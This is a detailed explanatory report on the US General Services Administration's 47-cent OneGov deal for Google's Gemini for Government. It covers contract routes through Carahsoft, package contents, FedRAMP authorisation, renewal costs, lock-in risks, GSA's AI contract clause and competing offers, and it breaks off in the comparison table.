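# The GSA OneGov agreement for Google's Gemini for Government

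## What GSA and Google agreed, and how OneGov works

Gemini for Government is a package of Google's AI models and cloud tools that US federal agencies can order for $0.47 per agency for a year. Google agreed this price with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. The agreement is part of OneGov, a programme that GSA began in April 2025 to negotiate prices and terms for the whole federal government as if it were one customer.

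GSA announced the agreement on 21 August 2025. Each agency would pay 47 cents for Google's AI tools. The offer was "valid through 2026" and added to an earlier discount on Google Workspace, the company's office software. GSA's release didn't specify how long the service would last, but *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025), which Google published the same day, put the price at "less than $0.50 per government agency for a year". The deadline therefore applies to placing the order, and an agency that orders gets twelve months of service. Google has extended the deadline twice, and it is now 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

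Michael Rigas, then GSA's acting administrator, presented the deal as progress towards President Trump's goal of getting AI into government quickly. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's contracting arm at the time, said another large supplier would give agencies "vital flexibility" in what they buy. Karen Dahut, who wrote Google's announcement as chief executive of its public-sector business, offered agencies "transparent pricing and a predictable path to realizing value". The first year's price was clear, but FedScoop noted at the time, in *Google's 'Gemini for Government' offers AI platform to federal agencies*, that the second year's was not. FedScoop's sources thought such prices were meant to speed up adoption and push officials to approve the tools sooner. Washington Technology, in *GSA, Google reach agreement on Gemini availability and pricing*, described the deal as the latest step in Google's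 push to build its government business.

### A line in a catalogue

Agencies can choose whether to use the agreement, and those that want Gemini place their own orders. At $0.47 per agency, orders from all 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act would total $11.28.

GSA secured a discount on Gemini for Government through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing set of contracts that lets agencies order commercial products at prices GSA and the sellers have already negotiated. A Schedule contract sets what a seller offers and on what terms, usually for years ahead, but not how much anyone will buy. Spending and purchase obligations begin when an individual agency places an order.

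An agency buying through OneGov still has to do most of its usual paperwork. *OneGov IT*, GSA's public web page for the programme, states that agencies must still compete their purchases. Buyers must follow part 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, which means obtaining quotes, documenting the choice and respecting their own agency's approval limits. They can also choose a different product if it suits them better.

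An executive at a government reseller made the same point less formally in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, an account of the programme's first year. The executive said OneGov is "like any other line item" on the Schedule, and that agencies that had read the press releases were mistaking a simple transaction for something huge. This is right about the legal form, but it understates the importance of the price, which no agency could have obtained on its own, and of the accompanying political pressure on officials to adopt AI.

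### Who answers to whom

Google makes the product, so GSA calls the company the original equipment manufacturer (OEM), a term borrowed from hardware. Agencies order from Carahsoft Technology, one of the largest resellers of technology to the US government, rather than from Google.

According to its page *GSA OneGov*, Carahsoft is the contractor on MAS contract 47QSWA18D008F, which runs from 22 August 2018 to 21 August 2028. Agencies email their purchase orders to Carahsoft with that number on them. Carahsoft's purchase guide, *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, lists the 47-cent offer as one item on the contract, with the product code Gem-Gov-Promo. An agency that already has a standing purchase agreement based on the GSA Schedule can use that instead, and Carahsoft's authorised dealers can also take part. In *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a post on Carahsoft's blog, Khalsa (2026)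 calls the firm the "Master Government Aggregator" for Google and its other suppliers. Carahsoft is a wholesaler that also works through smaller resellers and integrators.

Carahsoft answers to GSA for the Schedule contract, including its prices and terms, and to the agency for its order. Google answers to Carahsoft under whatever the two companies have agreed, and supplies the service the agency's staff use. GSA is responsible for the terms it negotiated. The agency must judge whether it needs the product and manage any order it places.

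The Department of Transportation used the same contract for a far larger purchase. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a September 2025 order, worth up to $89,096,755, in which the Office of the Secretary of Transportation bought a five-year licence for Google's office suite. Carahsoft is the contractor, and the order's reference number begins with Carahsoft's GSA contract number.

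For Gemini, a reseller is the prime contractor and Google works under it. This is the reverse of GSA's general description of OneGov in its answers to industry, where GSA writes that manufacturers "will remain the prime contractors" and that resellers will work under them. A buyer who relied on that description would look to the wrong company to enforce the contract.

Some officials also worry that agencies would find it harder to hold a vendor to account if GSA's contracting officers stood between them. Mike Horton, acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, told FedScoop that a contractor needs a statement of work tied to one agency's needs, and that he wanted "the hammer at the point where I need them to meet the goals". Another government AI leader expected to end up calling "somebody's voicemail who's not in your food chain".

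Lawrence Hale, who oversees technology contracting at GSA, replied that GSA is not a "middle-man" for routine product support, and that agencies still work directly with manufacturers and their partners. People on the vendor side agreed. Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's government sales, said that in a comparable deal with the Department of Health and Human Services, Carahsoft supplies the contract and some support, while OpenAI trains the staff itself.

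Hale's side is probably right about day-to-day support, since the people who run the product have good reason to keep a new customer happy. Horton's point about leverage is harder to dismiss in the case of Gemini. An agency can usually press a supplier by withholding payment, but withholding 47 cents would put no useful pressure on Google. The agency's real leverage comes a year later, when Google wants to charge a proper price and the agency can still leave.

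### The problem OneGov was meant to solve

For decades federal agencies negotiated separate contracts for the same software and often paid different prices for it. GSA says the terms also varied, which made security and suppliers' performance harder to oversee. It says government-wide spending data and reviews of individual orders show wide price differences for identical products. GSA gives no figures in its public answers, so the size of the problem is hard for outsiders to judge.

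Patrick Newbold, chief information officer at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called using OneGov a "no-brainer". He told an industry audience that the choice was between 50 agencies negotiating for similar services and one agency negotiating for all of them.

GSA launched OneGov on 29 April 2025, citing a recent government-wide agreement with Microsoft and Google's recent Workspace discount as models (GSA, 2025). Agencies had historically bought software through resellers, but GSA now wanted to negotiate directly with manufacturers, which it expected to bring clearer prices and better security. By the end of the year, it had completed 19 agreements.

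Many of these take the form of what GSA calls a limited-time offer, a discount that agencies can order until a stated date. The company proposes it. It fills in a form, attaches a spreadsheet of products and prices, and GSA decides whether to open talks. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) sets out the criteria:

- the product is already on sale and in broad use;
- the discount at least matches any other that is available;
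- all customers can use it, on new or existing contracts;
- it stays valid until 30 September 2027 or later.

GSA added that it would welcome any discount but was looking for direct relationships with vendors, "as opposed to any reseller arrangement". The Gemini offer predates this list and falls short of it because it closes in February 2027, even after two extensions, and runs through a reseller, Carahsoft.

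GSA says the early offers involve resellers because they belong to "an intentional transition period", during which agencies and suppliers can adjust before more deals move to direct contracts. Hale's remarks in 2025 make the transition sound less planned. In June he spoke of trying to "flip" the relationship between manufacturers and resellers. In December he told FedScoop that getting a large manufacturer onto the Schedule "takes time" and that manufacturers "don't have the capabilities to do the roles that resellers did". Those roles include migration, training, help with compliance and providing staff with security clearances.

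A direct deal was possible, though. In November 2025, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first AI platform to sign one with GSA. The programme's web page, which GSA updated in October 2026, still lists direct relationships "eliminating markup" and access "through value added resellers" in consecutive bullet points. Any markup on 47 cents is negligible, but a markup on the full price could matter to an agency that stays on and buys through the same reseller.

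According to Will, GSA said in September 2026 that OneGov had saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools. Any such estimate depends on what agencies would have paid otherwise, which is guesswork for tools that many of them had never bought. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, told FedScoop that a deal saves money only if the buyer needs the product and the price is lower than the buyer would have accepted.

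### The policy behind the deal

President Trump signed two orders in the spring of 2025 that gave GSA the opportunity to start OneGov. The first, *Executive Order 14240* (2025) of 20 March, put federal spending on common goods and services at about $490 billion a year and argued that GSA should do much more of the buying. It gave agency heads 60 days to propose which purchases to hand over. It also gave the director of the White House budget office 30 days to put GSA in charge of government-wide contracts for information technology, with exceptions allowed.

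The second, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14271* (2025) of 15 April, directs agencies to buy commercially available products "to the maximum extent practicable". A contracting officer who wants something custom-built must explain why, supply market research and a price analysis, and get written approval from a senior official. An off-the-shelf subscription such as Gemini is exempt from these requirements, so the order favours such products. GSA cited the order when it launched OneGov and again when it announced the Google deal. *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy” to Further Administration’s Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, also treats the launch of OneGov as a first step in carrying out the order.

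Neither order contains the words "artificial intelligence". The AI element came in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan, the White House's programme for AI policy. Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025), a law-firm summary, lists two proposals that bear directly on Gemini. Agencies were to ensure that employees whose work could benefit from "frontier language models" (the most capable ones) had access to them and training in their use. GSA was to lead work on an "AI procurement toolbox". According to the plan's text, as quoted by The Hill, this would let any agency "easily choose among multiple models" while complying with privacy and transparency law.

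On 5 August 2025, GSA announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the MAS, which it presented as support for the plan. xAI's Grok had joined the month before. In mid-August GSA launched USAi, a service where agencies can try the main models before buying one. Gemini had been on the MAS for sixteen days when GSA and Google announced the 47-cent price on 21 August. Their agreement added a bundle of tools and removed cost as a reason for agencies to wait.

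None of this requires an agency to choose Google. The plan calls for staff to have access to language models, which a department could provide through any supplier on the Schedule.

### What the public can see

GSA publishes an outline of each OneGov deal in a public web listing. The Gemini entry gives the price, related discounts on cloud services, the closing date, the contract route and the eligible buyers, which are limited to federal agencies. A separate discount sheet, which only authenticated government users can open, holds what GSA describes as "the latest details of each agreement and how to redeem them".

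For officials with a government login, the discount sheet is the place to start. Everyone else has to piece the terms together from the listing, the press releases and Carahsoft's sales material, which come from parties with a stake in the deal and go out of date. In August 2026, for example, Khalsa warned agencies that the offer "expires strictly on September 30, 2026", but Google extended it the following month.

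## Checking what the 47-cent package contains

Gemini for Government lets federal employees use a chat window to search their agency's files, ask questions about a set of documents and build simple automated assistants. Most of it is a renamed commercial product. According to Google Cloud's setup instructions for agencies, the package includes the Standard edition of Gemini Enterprise, which Google also sells to companies.

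The documents use different names for the same products. Google (2024) launched its workplace search and AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps) as Agentspace. In October 2025, two months after the GSA deal, Google made Agentspace part of a new product, Gemini Enterprise. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (Kurian, 2025) presents it as a single entry point for AI at work. NotebookLM, a tool for studying a chosen set of documents, became Gemini Notebook in July 2026. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) describes it as "the same standalone product". Vertex AI, the platform on which developers build with Google's models and adapt them, is now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Carahsoft's purchase guide uses the old names and Khalsa uses the new ones, but both are selling the same item.

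"Gemini for government services" is a different product from Gemini for Government. Will (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'*, that Google had opened a preview of it to federal, state and local governments. It combines the Gemini platform with ready-made skills for government work, such as interpreting policy, supporting procurement and rewriting official text in plain language. Google said the Department of Health and Human Services was already using it. GSA's November description of the 47-cent offer, as Will reported it, doesn't mention this product, so an agency that wants it should ask for a separate price.

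### Working through a records request

Khalsa suggests using the package to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for federal records. For example, someone might ask a transport agency for all its records on a bridge closure.

The records officer would start with enterprise search, which can cover email, shared drives and other systems in one query. Connectors link the search to those systems, and Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* describes two types. A federated connector sends the query to the original system and returns the matches without copying the data into Google Cloud. An ingestion connector copies the data into Google Cloud and indexes it, and the copy stays until someone updates or removes it. The agency then has a second set of records to secure, which it would also have to move or delete if it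 ever left Google.

Search results depend on who is searching. Gemini Enterprise applies the permissions of the source system, according to Google Cloud's comparison of editions, so employees should see only files they could already open. This keeps personnel files from colleagues who lack access, but a records officer without access to the engineers' folders could also get an incomplete answer and not realise it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*, Google added a control in September 2026 that lets administrators set further limits on individual apps and data stores.

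Once the search finds a few hundred documents, the officer could load them into Gemini Notebook and ask for a timeline of the closure, or for every document that mentions a safety inspection. Gemini models read the documents and write the answers, and users can choose among the models their administrator allows. If the officer needs background, the Deep Research agent can run a series of searches and write up what it finds. The Idea Generation agent, which proposes and ranks ideas, and Veo, Google's video generator, have no obvious use in this task, though the agent might help someone plan a public consultation and Veo would be better suited to making a training film.

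An office that handles many requests could also use Agent Designer, the no-code tool for building agents from descriptions in ordinary language. Google Cloud promotes it for repetitive administrative tasks with several steps. The records officer might build an agent that drafts acknowledgement letters and suggests which office should search for the records. If that officer later leaves, an administrator can transfer the agent to a colleague only if the officer had already shared it.

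A person still has to decide what the law allows the agency to withhold. Khalsa claims that the tools speed up this work "drastically" but offers no measurements. Any time saved is likely to come from finding and sorting documents. Redaction will probably remain slow, because one missed line can expose someone's private information.

### What 47 cents covers

Google and its partners describe the package in broad terms, and the limits have to be pieced together from several documents.

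| Item | Price | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Search, notebooks, ready-made agents, agent builder | Within the 47 cents | GSA, Carahsoft |
| Storage and indexing of data | Within the 47 cents | Carahsoft |
| Setting up the cloud environment, and training | Within the 47 cents | Khalsa |
| Google's own cloud services | 20% off list price | GSA |
| Some charges for moving data out | 50% off | GSA |
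| Extra Google security products | Discounted | Dahut |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Billed by use | Google Cloud |

The cloud environment in the third row is what Google calls a landing zone, meaning the accounts, networks and security settings an agency needs before it can safely load data. Khalsa writes that the price covers a full landing zone, training resources and reviews of the agency's technical design. None of these appear in GSA's public listing, so an agency should have Carahsoft write them into the quote.

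Even with a complete landing zone, someone has to connect the agency's older systems and correct file permissions that were already too loose. A government AI leader complained to FedScoop that the AI companies were not "eating the cost of integration". Emily Murphy, the former GSA head, answered that an agency paying full price for a licence would face the same costs. She is right, but that means agencies can tell very little from the 47-cent price about what a project will cost.

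Model tuning is the least clear item. Tuning means training a model further on an agency's own examples so that it learns a house style or a specialised way of classifying cases. Agencies can do this in Vertex AI. Dahut wrote that Gemini for Government "pairs with" Vertex AI, which suggests that Vertex AI is a companion product. Neither Google nor GSA has said publicly that the 47 cents covers tuning. Agencies will probably pay for it separately, based on use, with the 20% discount on cloud services.

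Ordinary office use shouldn't produce a surprise bill, because when an agency reaches its quota, Google Cloud stops further requests instead of charging for them. But a few heavy users could exhaust a shared allowance and leave their colleagues without the service. In October 2026 Google gave administrators of the Standard edition a way to cap each person's use. Storage also has a shared limit of 30 gibibytes (about 32 gigabytes) per user.

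Usage-based charges mostly apply to features for specialists. An administrator must switch on the Claude models before anyone can incur charges for them. Google also charges by use for AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, and for programming tools when an organisation routes their traffic through its own gateway. These terms cover Gemini Enterprise generally, so a federal buyer should check which of these features its subscription offers.

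Egress fees, the charges for moving data out of Google Cloud, matter most to an agency that may leave. GSA listed the 50% discount on some of these fees in August 2026. Will's report on the November extension mentions the 20% discount on cloud services but not the egress discount. An agency planning to copy large archives into Google Cloud should check whether the egress discount still applies and for how long.

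### Workspace and the security suite

Google Workspace is a separate purchase. In April 2025, GSA announced a 71% discount on it, initially until 30 September. GSA still cites the 71% figure in its entry for Gemini, but its entry for Workspace gives the 2026 terms as 67% off until 31 December.

Khalsa puts the Workspace discount at "up to 68%" in one paragraph and "up to 69%" in another. The same post lists annual prices of $257.40 for the Enterprise Plus bundle and $176.64 for Frontline Worker Plus, a version for staff who don't work at a desk. The first price is exactly 67% below $780 ($65 a month), and the second is exactly 68% below $552 ($46 a month), so GSA's figure and Khalsa's lower one are probably both right for different bundles. The prices are evidently per user. At $257.40 each a year, five years of Workspace for 70,000 people would cost about $90 million, close to the $89 million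 ceiling on the Department of Transportation's order.

The Workspace bundles include Gemini and Gemini Notebook, so an agency that already pays for Workspace may have much of what its staff would use each day. It should check what Gemini for Government would add. The most likely additions are search across systems outside Workspace and the ability to build and manage agents.

Google's security suite is a third offer, at an average of 59% off until 31 December 2026. It includes tools for detecting attacks, intelligence on hackers and Security Command Center Premium, which monitors an agency's cloud for weaknesses. Gemini for Government has its own basic protections, such as identity checks and threat detection. But Google recommends Compliance Manager to agencies that want to track whether their setup still meets federal security rules, and Compliance Manager requires Security Command Center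 Premium. An agency should check whether it would have to buy Security Command Center Premium separately.

### High-authorised parts in a Low-authorised platform

FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, sets its requirements by how much harm a breach could do. The Low level applies when a breach would do limited harm, Moderate when the harm would be serious, and High when it would be severe, as with some police and health records.

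The announcements of August 2025 gave the impression that Gemini for Government had reached the top level. GSA described Google Cloud Platform products as authorised at High, and Dahut wrote that the package included "FedRAMP High-authorized security and compliance features". But a Google spokesperson told FedScoop that the individual features had High authorisation and that Google was still evaluating compliance for the new platform. On 21 January 2026 the platform received its own certification, at Low. Five days later, a Google post promoting the package, *Gemini for Government* (Mitchell, 2026), repeated Dahut's phrase about High-authorised features without mentioning the Low certification.

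Google's statements can all be true, because a FedRAMP authorisation applies to a defined set of services, and one service can belong to two sets. Google had already obtained High authorisation for more than 100 cloud services, including Vertex AI, according to FedScoop's *Google earns FedRAMP High authorization for more than 100 additional commercial services*. BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data, also has High authorisation. It is part of the Gemini for Government package too, which FedRAMP certified at Low, but neither level affects the other. Individual features also need checking, because Google Cloud warns that parts of an authorised service may not be authorised.

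An agency therefore has two ways to run the product. The setup is fairly simple under the Low certification, but Google Cloud limits that certification to "publicly releasable information with minimal sensitivity". For more sensitive information, Google directs agencies to its High configuration, which requires them to put everything in a restricted area of Google's cloud called an Assured Workloads folder, keep the app in US data centres and turn off features that lack authorisation. Some of those features can't be turned off, so Google tells agencies to train their staff not to use them.

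The agency's emails and memos in the bridge request don't fit Google's description of Low data. Some will contain personal details, and nobody knows which documents the public may see until an officer has reviewed them. An agency that wants to use Gemini for records requests, as Khalsa recommends, will therefore generally need the High configuration.

At first, that configuration was of little use for the task. The November 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* listed few approved features beyond the Gemini models, document uploads, a form of web search and access to data stored in Google Cloud. By September 2026 Google had added Deep Research, Agent Designer, most of Gemini Notebook and connectors to Microsoft and Google email. Veo, which Google's chief executive had singled out when the deal was announced, was still on the list of features to turn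 off, although staff could make images with another Google tool, Nano Banana. The Idea Generation agent isn't on the list of authorised features.

Google also softened its warning about the features that agencies can't disable. In 2025 it told agencies that using these features would make their environment non-compliant. It now recommends a risk assessment before using them, but they still lack authorisation. The agency's own officials must approve the system before staff put government data into it.

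In September 2026, FedRAMP's public Marketplace entry, *Gemini for Government*, still showed the product certified at Low, with two authorisations. Google Cloud had counted one in June, so a second agency may have approved the product over the summer. Google's High-authorised services have a separate Marketplace entry, "Google Services", the one to check before loading sensitive records. The next assessment of the Low certification is due on 21 January 2027, about five weeks before the 47-cent offer closes.

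## Ordering the package and planning for the end of the low price

An agency ordering Gemini for Government spends more on staff time than on fees. The harder questions are how many people should use it, when the low-priced year ends, and what happens to the agency's data if the agency doesn't renew.

Only federal agencies can take the offer, although GSA says an agency may authorise a contractor in writing to order on its behalf when the purchase supports a government contract. Existing Google customers also qualify, according to Carahsoft's purchase guide. The buyer asks Carahsoft for a quote for item Gem-Gov-Promo on contract 47QSWA18D008F, records why the agency chose it, and sends a purchase order.

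The guide describes the promotion as available "exclusively on the GSA schedule". But Khalsa wrote in September 2025 that Google could match the discount on other government contracts if an agency's purchasing rules required it. An agency that prefers another contract can ask Google for the discount, but should get its agreement in writing.

A standard order covers 1,000 users, and Carahsoft adds more at no charge during the promotion. In August 2026, Khalsa described the 1,000 licences as a required baseline. A minimum of that size doesn't matter at 47 cents, but an office of 200 people should ask whether it would still apply at renewal.

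### The rules for a 47-cent order

GSA tells buyers to follow part 8.4 of the federal purchasing rules, with no exception for small orders. Under the long-standing version of part 8.4, a buyer can place an order below the "micro-purchase threshold" with any Schedule contractor that meets the agency's needs, without seeking competing quotes. That threshold rose to $15,000 for most purchases in October 2025. The administration has been rewriting the purchasing rules since 2025, so a contracting officer should check the current text and the agency's own policy.

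A renewal could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the exemption wouldn't apply. The agency would normally have to seek quotes from several contractors or justify in writing why only one brand meets its needs. An agency that has spent a year building its work around Gemini may find that easy to justify, so a cheap trial can weaken later competition.

The most likely legal reason for charging 47 cents instead of nothing is the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from accepting "voluntary services" in most circumstances. Congress worried that suppliers would do unpaid work and then ask for money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, has long allowed free services if the supplier agrees in writing not to seek payment. Agencies could therefore probably have accepted Gemini for free, and GSA's listing includes a free first year of Microsoft's Copilot.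 A token price is still useful because it makes the deal an ordinary purchase, so each agency's lawyers don't have to decide whether the agency can accept a free service.

### When the offer closes and when the service ends

An agency has to track both the offer window, when it may order at 47 cents, and the promotional year, the 12 months of service that the order buys.

Early accounts differed on when the offer would end. In its August 2025 announcement, GSA said the offer would run "through 2026", but two weeks later Khalsa gave the end date as 30 September 2026, which GSA's own listing later used. GSA may have meant the federal fiscal year 2026, which ended that day. Anyone who took "2026" to mean the calendar year would have expected three more months.

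*Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) reported that, as of 17 September 2026, Gemini was the only OneGov discount still due to expire at the end of the month. Google extended the offer before then, but only until Sunday 15 November, and it lapsed. On Tuesday 17 November, GSA's website showed a new closing date of 28 February 2027. Will reported that Google refused to comment on the second extension and that GSA did not immediately respond.

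Google may extend the offer again, but an agency can't plan on it. Both extensions came at the last minute, and the first added only about six weeks.

An agency that orders late probably gets a full year of service. GSA's listing gives the price as $0.47 "for 12 months", and Khalsa wrote that customers who bought by the deadline would pay it "for the first 12 months". On that reading, an agency that orders on 28 February 2027 would have the service until late February 2028. Carahsoft's guide is less clear, because it offers free additional users "during promotional period" and requires renewal when that period ends, but the only end date it gives is the last day for ordering. The buyer should have the order state the first and last days of service and that extra users stay free until the last day.

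The start date matters because an agency can't use the service for real work until its own officials have approved it. If the year begins with the order and approval takes four months, staff get eight months of use. An agency that isn't ready could ask Carahsoft to start the year when it activates the service.

Agencies that ordered in the first days of the offer finished their promotional year in August 2026. Neither GSA's listing nor Carahsoft's guide states whether such an agency may order again at 47 cents. The guide requires agencies to renew at a price per user, which suggests that it may not. But the guide also lets existing Google customers order, without excluding those who have already had the promotion, and Google has since extended the offer twice. An agency whose year is about to end risks nothing by asking for a second one before 28 February.

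### What 5,000 users could cost

Carahsoft's guide says customers "must renew at a per user price" but gives no figure, and directs buyers to its sales team. The best available comparison is Google's commercial price. The government package is based on the Standard edition of Gemini Enterprise, which started at $30 per user a month when Google launched it in October 2025. A federal customer might pay much less, and Google may have changed the commercial price since.

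An agency with 5,000 users pays $0.47 in total for the promotional year. The next year, each dollar of the monthly price per user adds $60,000 to the annual bill (5,000 users × 12 months). At $30 per user per month, the bill would be $1.8 million.

| Monthly price per user | 1,500 users | 5,000 users |
|---|---:|---:|
| $30.00 (commercial launch price) | $540,000 | $1,800,000 |
| $15.00 (half that price) | $270,000 | $900,000 |
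| $9.90 (67% off, as GSA lists for Workspace) | $178,200 | $594,000 |

The two discounted rows are illustrations, because Google has not promised either discount. They exclude charges for specialist features and cloud services, and the cost of the agency's own staff.

The number of accounts an agency pays for matters as much as the discount. While extra accounts are free, an agency has no reason to limit them, and it may reach renewal with 5,000 accounts but only 1,500 regular users. Paying the full $30 for those 1,500 would cost less than paying $9.90 for all 5,000. An agency should therefore record from the first month how often people use the service and what they use it for.

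Google might also change what it charges for. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI replaced its flat fee for agencies with a discount on usage. A renewal quote should therefore cover any usage charges as well as the price per user.

### Could an agency still leave?

Mike Horton, the former acting AI chief at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that suppliers offering low prices were "trying to lock me into their product." He expected them to encourage agencies to build systems and working habits around their products, then raise the price once leaving had become too slow and expensive.

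GSA publicly denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying that agencies still choose their own products and that manufacturers and resellers still compete for orders. Lawrence Hale, the GSA technology contracting official, said the AI deals let agencies explore new tools at low risk. He said GSA had deliberately made the early deals temporary and would look at demand, performance and market conditions before deciding what should follow.

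That doesn't address Horton's concern, which was how hard it would be to leave once the price had risen. His argument also predicts a temporary discount.

Emily Murphy's point about integration costs is a better reply. An agency would face those costs even at full price, but the discount can lead it to take them on before it knows what keeping the product will cost.

Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said OneGov prices "will eventually increase", according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*. She argued that the offers had already created significant value for agencies, and said some agencies might have used OneGov prices as leverage when negotiating their own contracts. That leverage would help an agency renewing Gemini only if it could credibly switch to another product.

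How credibly an agency can threaten to switch to a competitor depends on what it has built. Staff who use Gemini mainly to summarise documents and draft text could switch with some retraining. Leaving would be much harder for an agency that had built dozens of automated assistants in Google's Agent Designer and connected them to its case files. It would have to rebuild and test each one, and its security officials would have to approve the replacement.

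Horton's warning is therefore right for the second kind of agency but exaggerated for the first. His prediction of a price of "a million dollars a minute" was plainly a joke, but a smaller increase could still strain budgets. Agencies typically spend about 80% of their IT budgets on running and maintaining existing systems, according to FedScoop, which cited the Government Accountability Office. That leaves little room for a new annual bill and suggests that agencies rarely get rid of old systems.

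Google could have eased the worry by publishing a renewal price. FedScoop asked the AI companies other than OpenAI how their deals might change after the initial period, but none replied before publication.

### What the White House asks of buyers

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) addressed lock-in four months before the Gemini deal in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The memorandum tells agencies to pay attention to data portability, meaning the ability to move data out in a usable form, and to whether products will work with other systems over the long term, so that they avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor".

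According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the memo recommends that agencies ask for terms on portability, knowledge transfer from the supplier and transparent pricing. For Gemini, portability would mean getting back the agency's notebooks, its indexed data and the instructions for its assistants. Knowledge transfer would mean that agency staff, or a new supplier, learned enough about the setup to replace it. The pricing terms would need to show what the agency will pay after the 47-cent price ends.

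OMB is stricter about using government data to train AI. According to the National Law Review's summary, contracts should stop a supplier from using an agency's data to train or develop AI systems without the agency's explicit consent. The OECD describes a narrower ban on training public AI models with non-public government data. On either reading, an agency shouldn't load internal email into Gemini until it has found the contract clause that forbids such training.

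M-25-22 instructs agencies but doesn't bind Google, so an agency gets these protections only if they appear in the Schedule contract, Google's terms or the agency's own order. A buyer spending 47 cents on a catalogue item has little power to demand special terms, so the terms GSA puts into the contract for everyone matter a great deal.

### GSA's AI clause

In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard AI clause for all new and existing Schedule contracts. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA would add the clause to existing contracts by sending every contractor the same modification and giving each one 60 days to accept. Contracting officers could in theory grant exceptions but often refused.

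After two rounds of comments, GSA issued a final version of the clause, which took effect on 19 October. It used a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulations while it prepares a permanent rule. Contracting officers may decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

Gemini for Government fits the description of products covered by GSA's AI contract clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agentic systems and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, if the model handles government data. But Carahsoft's contract dates from 2018, so the clause doesn't apply to it automatically. GSA planned to include the clause in an update to Schedule contracts on 6 November 2026. If contractors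 again had 60 days to accept, Carahsoft would have until about 5 January 2027. Before ordering, an agency should ask whether Carahsoft has accepted the change and request a copy of the modification. If Carahsoft hasn't accepted, the agency can ask for the same terms in its order.

The clause would help a buyer by overriding conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. It would also require the contractor to report a material violation within 72 hours and to disclose changes that materially weaken the model's safeguards or performance within seven days. The government could suspend use of the model at any time. Carahsoft would remain responsible for carrying out the clause, and relevant duties would extend to Google as the company handling the data.

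The final version also protects what GSA calls "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works. For example, a month of questions to Gemini from one office could show which company it was investigating, even though a single question might disclose nothing. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University who had proposed a similar test, welcomed the change but still saw "a lot of work to do" on protecting such information without putting suppliers off (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

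PubKGroup reported that the June draft banned using government data to train models. GSA later revised several definitions of data, so an agency should check the final text on this point.

The clause covers almost none of the cost of leaving. If the government ends a contract because the contractor is at fault, the contractor can owe money towards shutting the system down, but GSA capped that sum at 25% of the order's value, which would be about 12 cents for this order.

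### What to settle before ordering

An agency should start with the budget, because federal agencies plan their spending long before they receive the money. If an agency orders on 15 January 2027 and its service runs to 14 January 2028, the renewal would fall in fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. Congress often opens a fiscal year with stopgap funding that generally can't pay for new activities, and a bill that jumps from 47 cents to $1 million could raise questions under that limit. The agency should ask Carahsoft for a written renewal price, or at least a maximum, before it orders. If Carahsoft won't give one, the agency can budget at the commercial price and decide how many users it could afford.

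The order should also specify what data Google will return if the agency leaves, in which formats, how long the agency will have to collect it and when Google will delete its copies. Connectors that leave data in the agency's own systems make leaving easier because there are fewer copies to recover. A few months into the service, staff should export one notebook and one assistant and try to recreate them in another product. If that takes a week, the agency will know how much work leaving would involve while it still has time to build fewer of them.

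Finally, the agency needs to set a deadline, well before the last day of service, for deciding whether to renew. In this example, officials might review the usage records in July 2027 and decide by the end of August, leaving about four months to collect quotes or move to another product. The order should also state that the service ends on 14 January 2028 unless the agency places a new order, so that it doesn't renew automatically if officials miss the deadline.

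## Comparing the offer with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others

Google was the third large AI company to offer federal agencies its tools through OneGov for almost nothing. OpenAI made the first such offer on 6 August 2025, and Anthropic matched its $1 price six days later. Google then charged less than both, and by November xAI and Perplexity had offered even lower prices. The table gives the terms of these first offers, mainly from GSA's public listing and FedScoop's account of OneGov's first year.

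| Vendor | Announced | Price | Length | Included | Who may buy | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | 1 year | ChatGPT Enterprise, training, 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models | Federal agencies | Carahsoft |
| Anthropic | 12 August 2025 | $1 per agency | Up to 1 year | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government, technical support | All three branches | GSA names none |
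| Google | 21 August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | 1 year | Gemini models, search, notebooks, agent tools | Federal agencies | Carahsoft |
| xAI | September 2025 | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | 18 months | Grok 4, Grok 4 Mini, help from xAI's engineers | Federal organisations | GSA names none |
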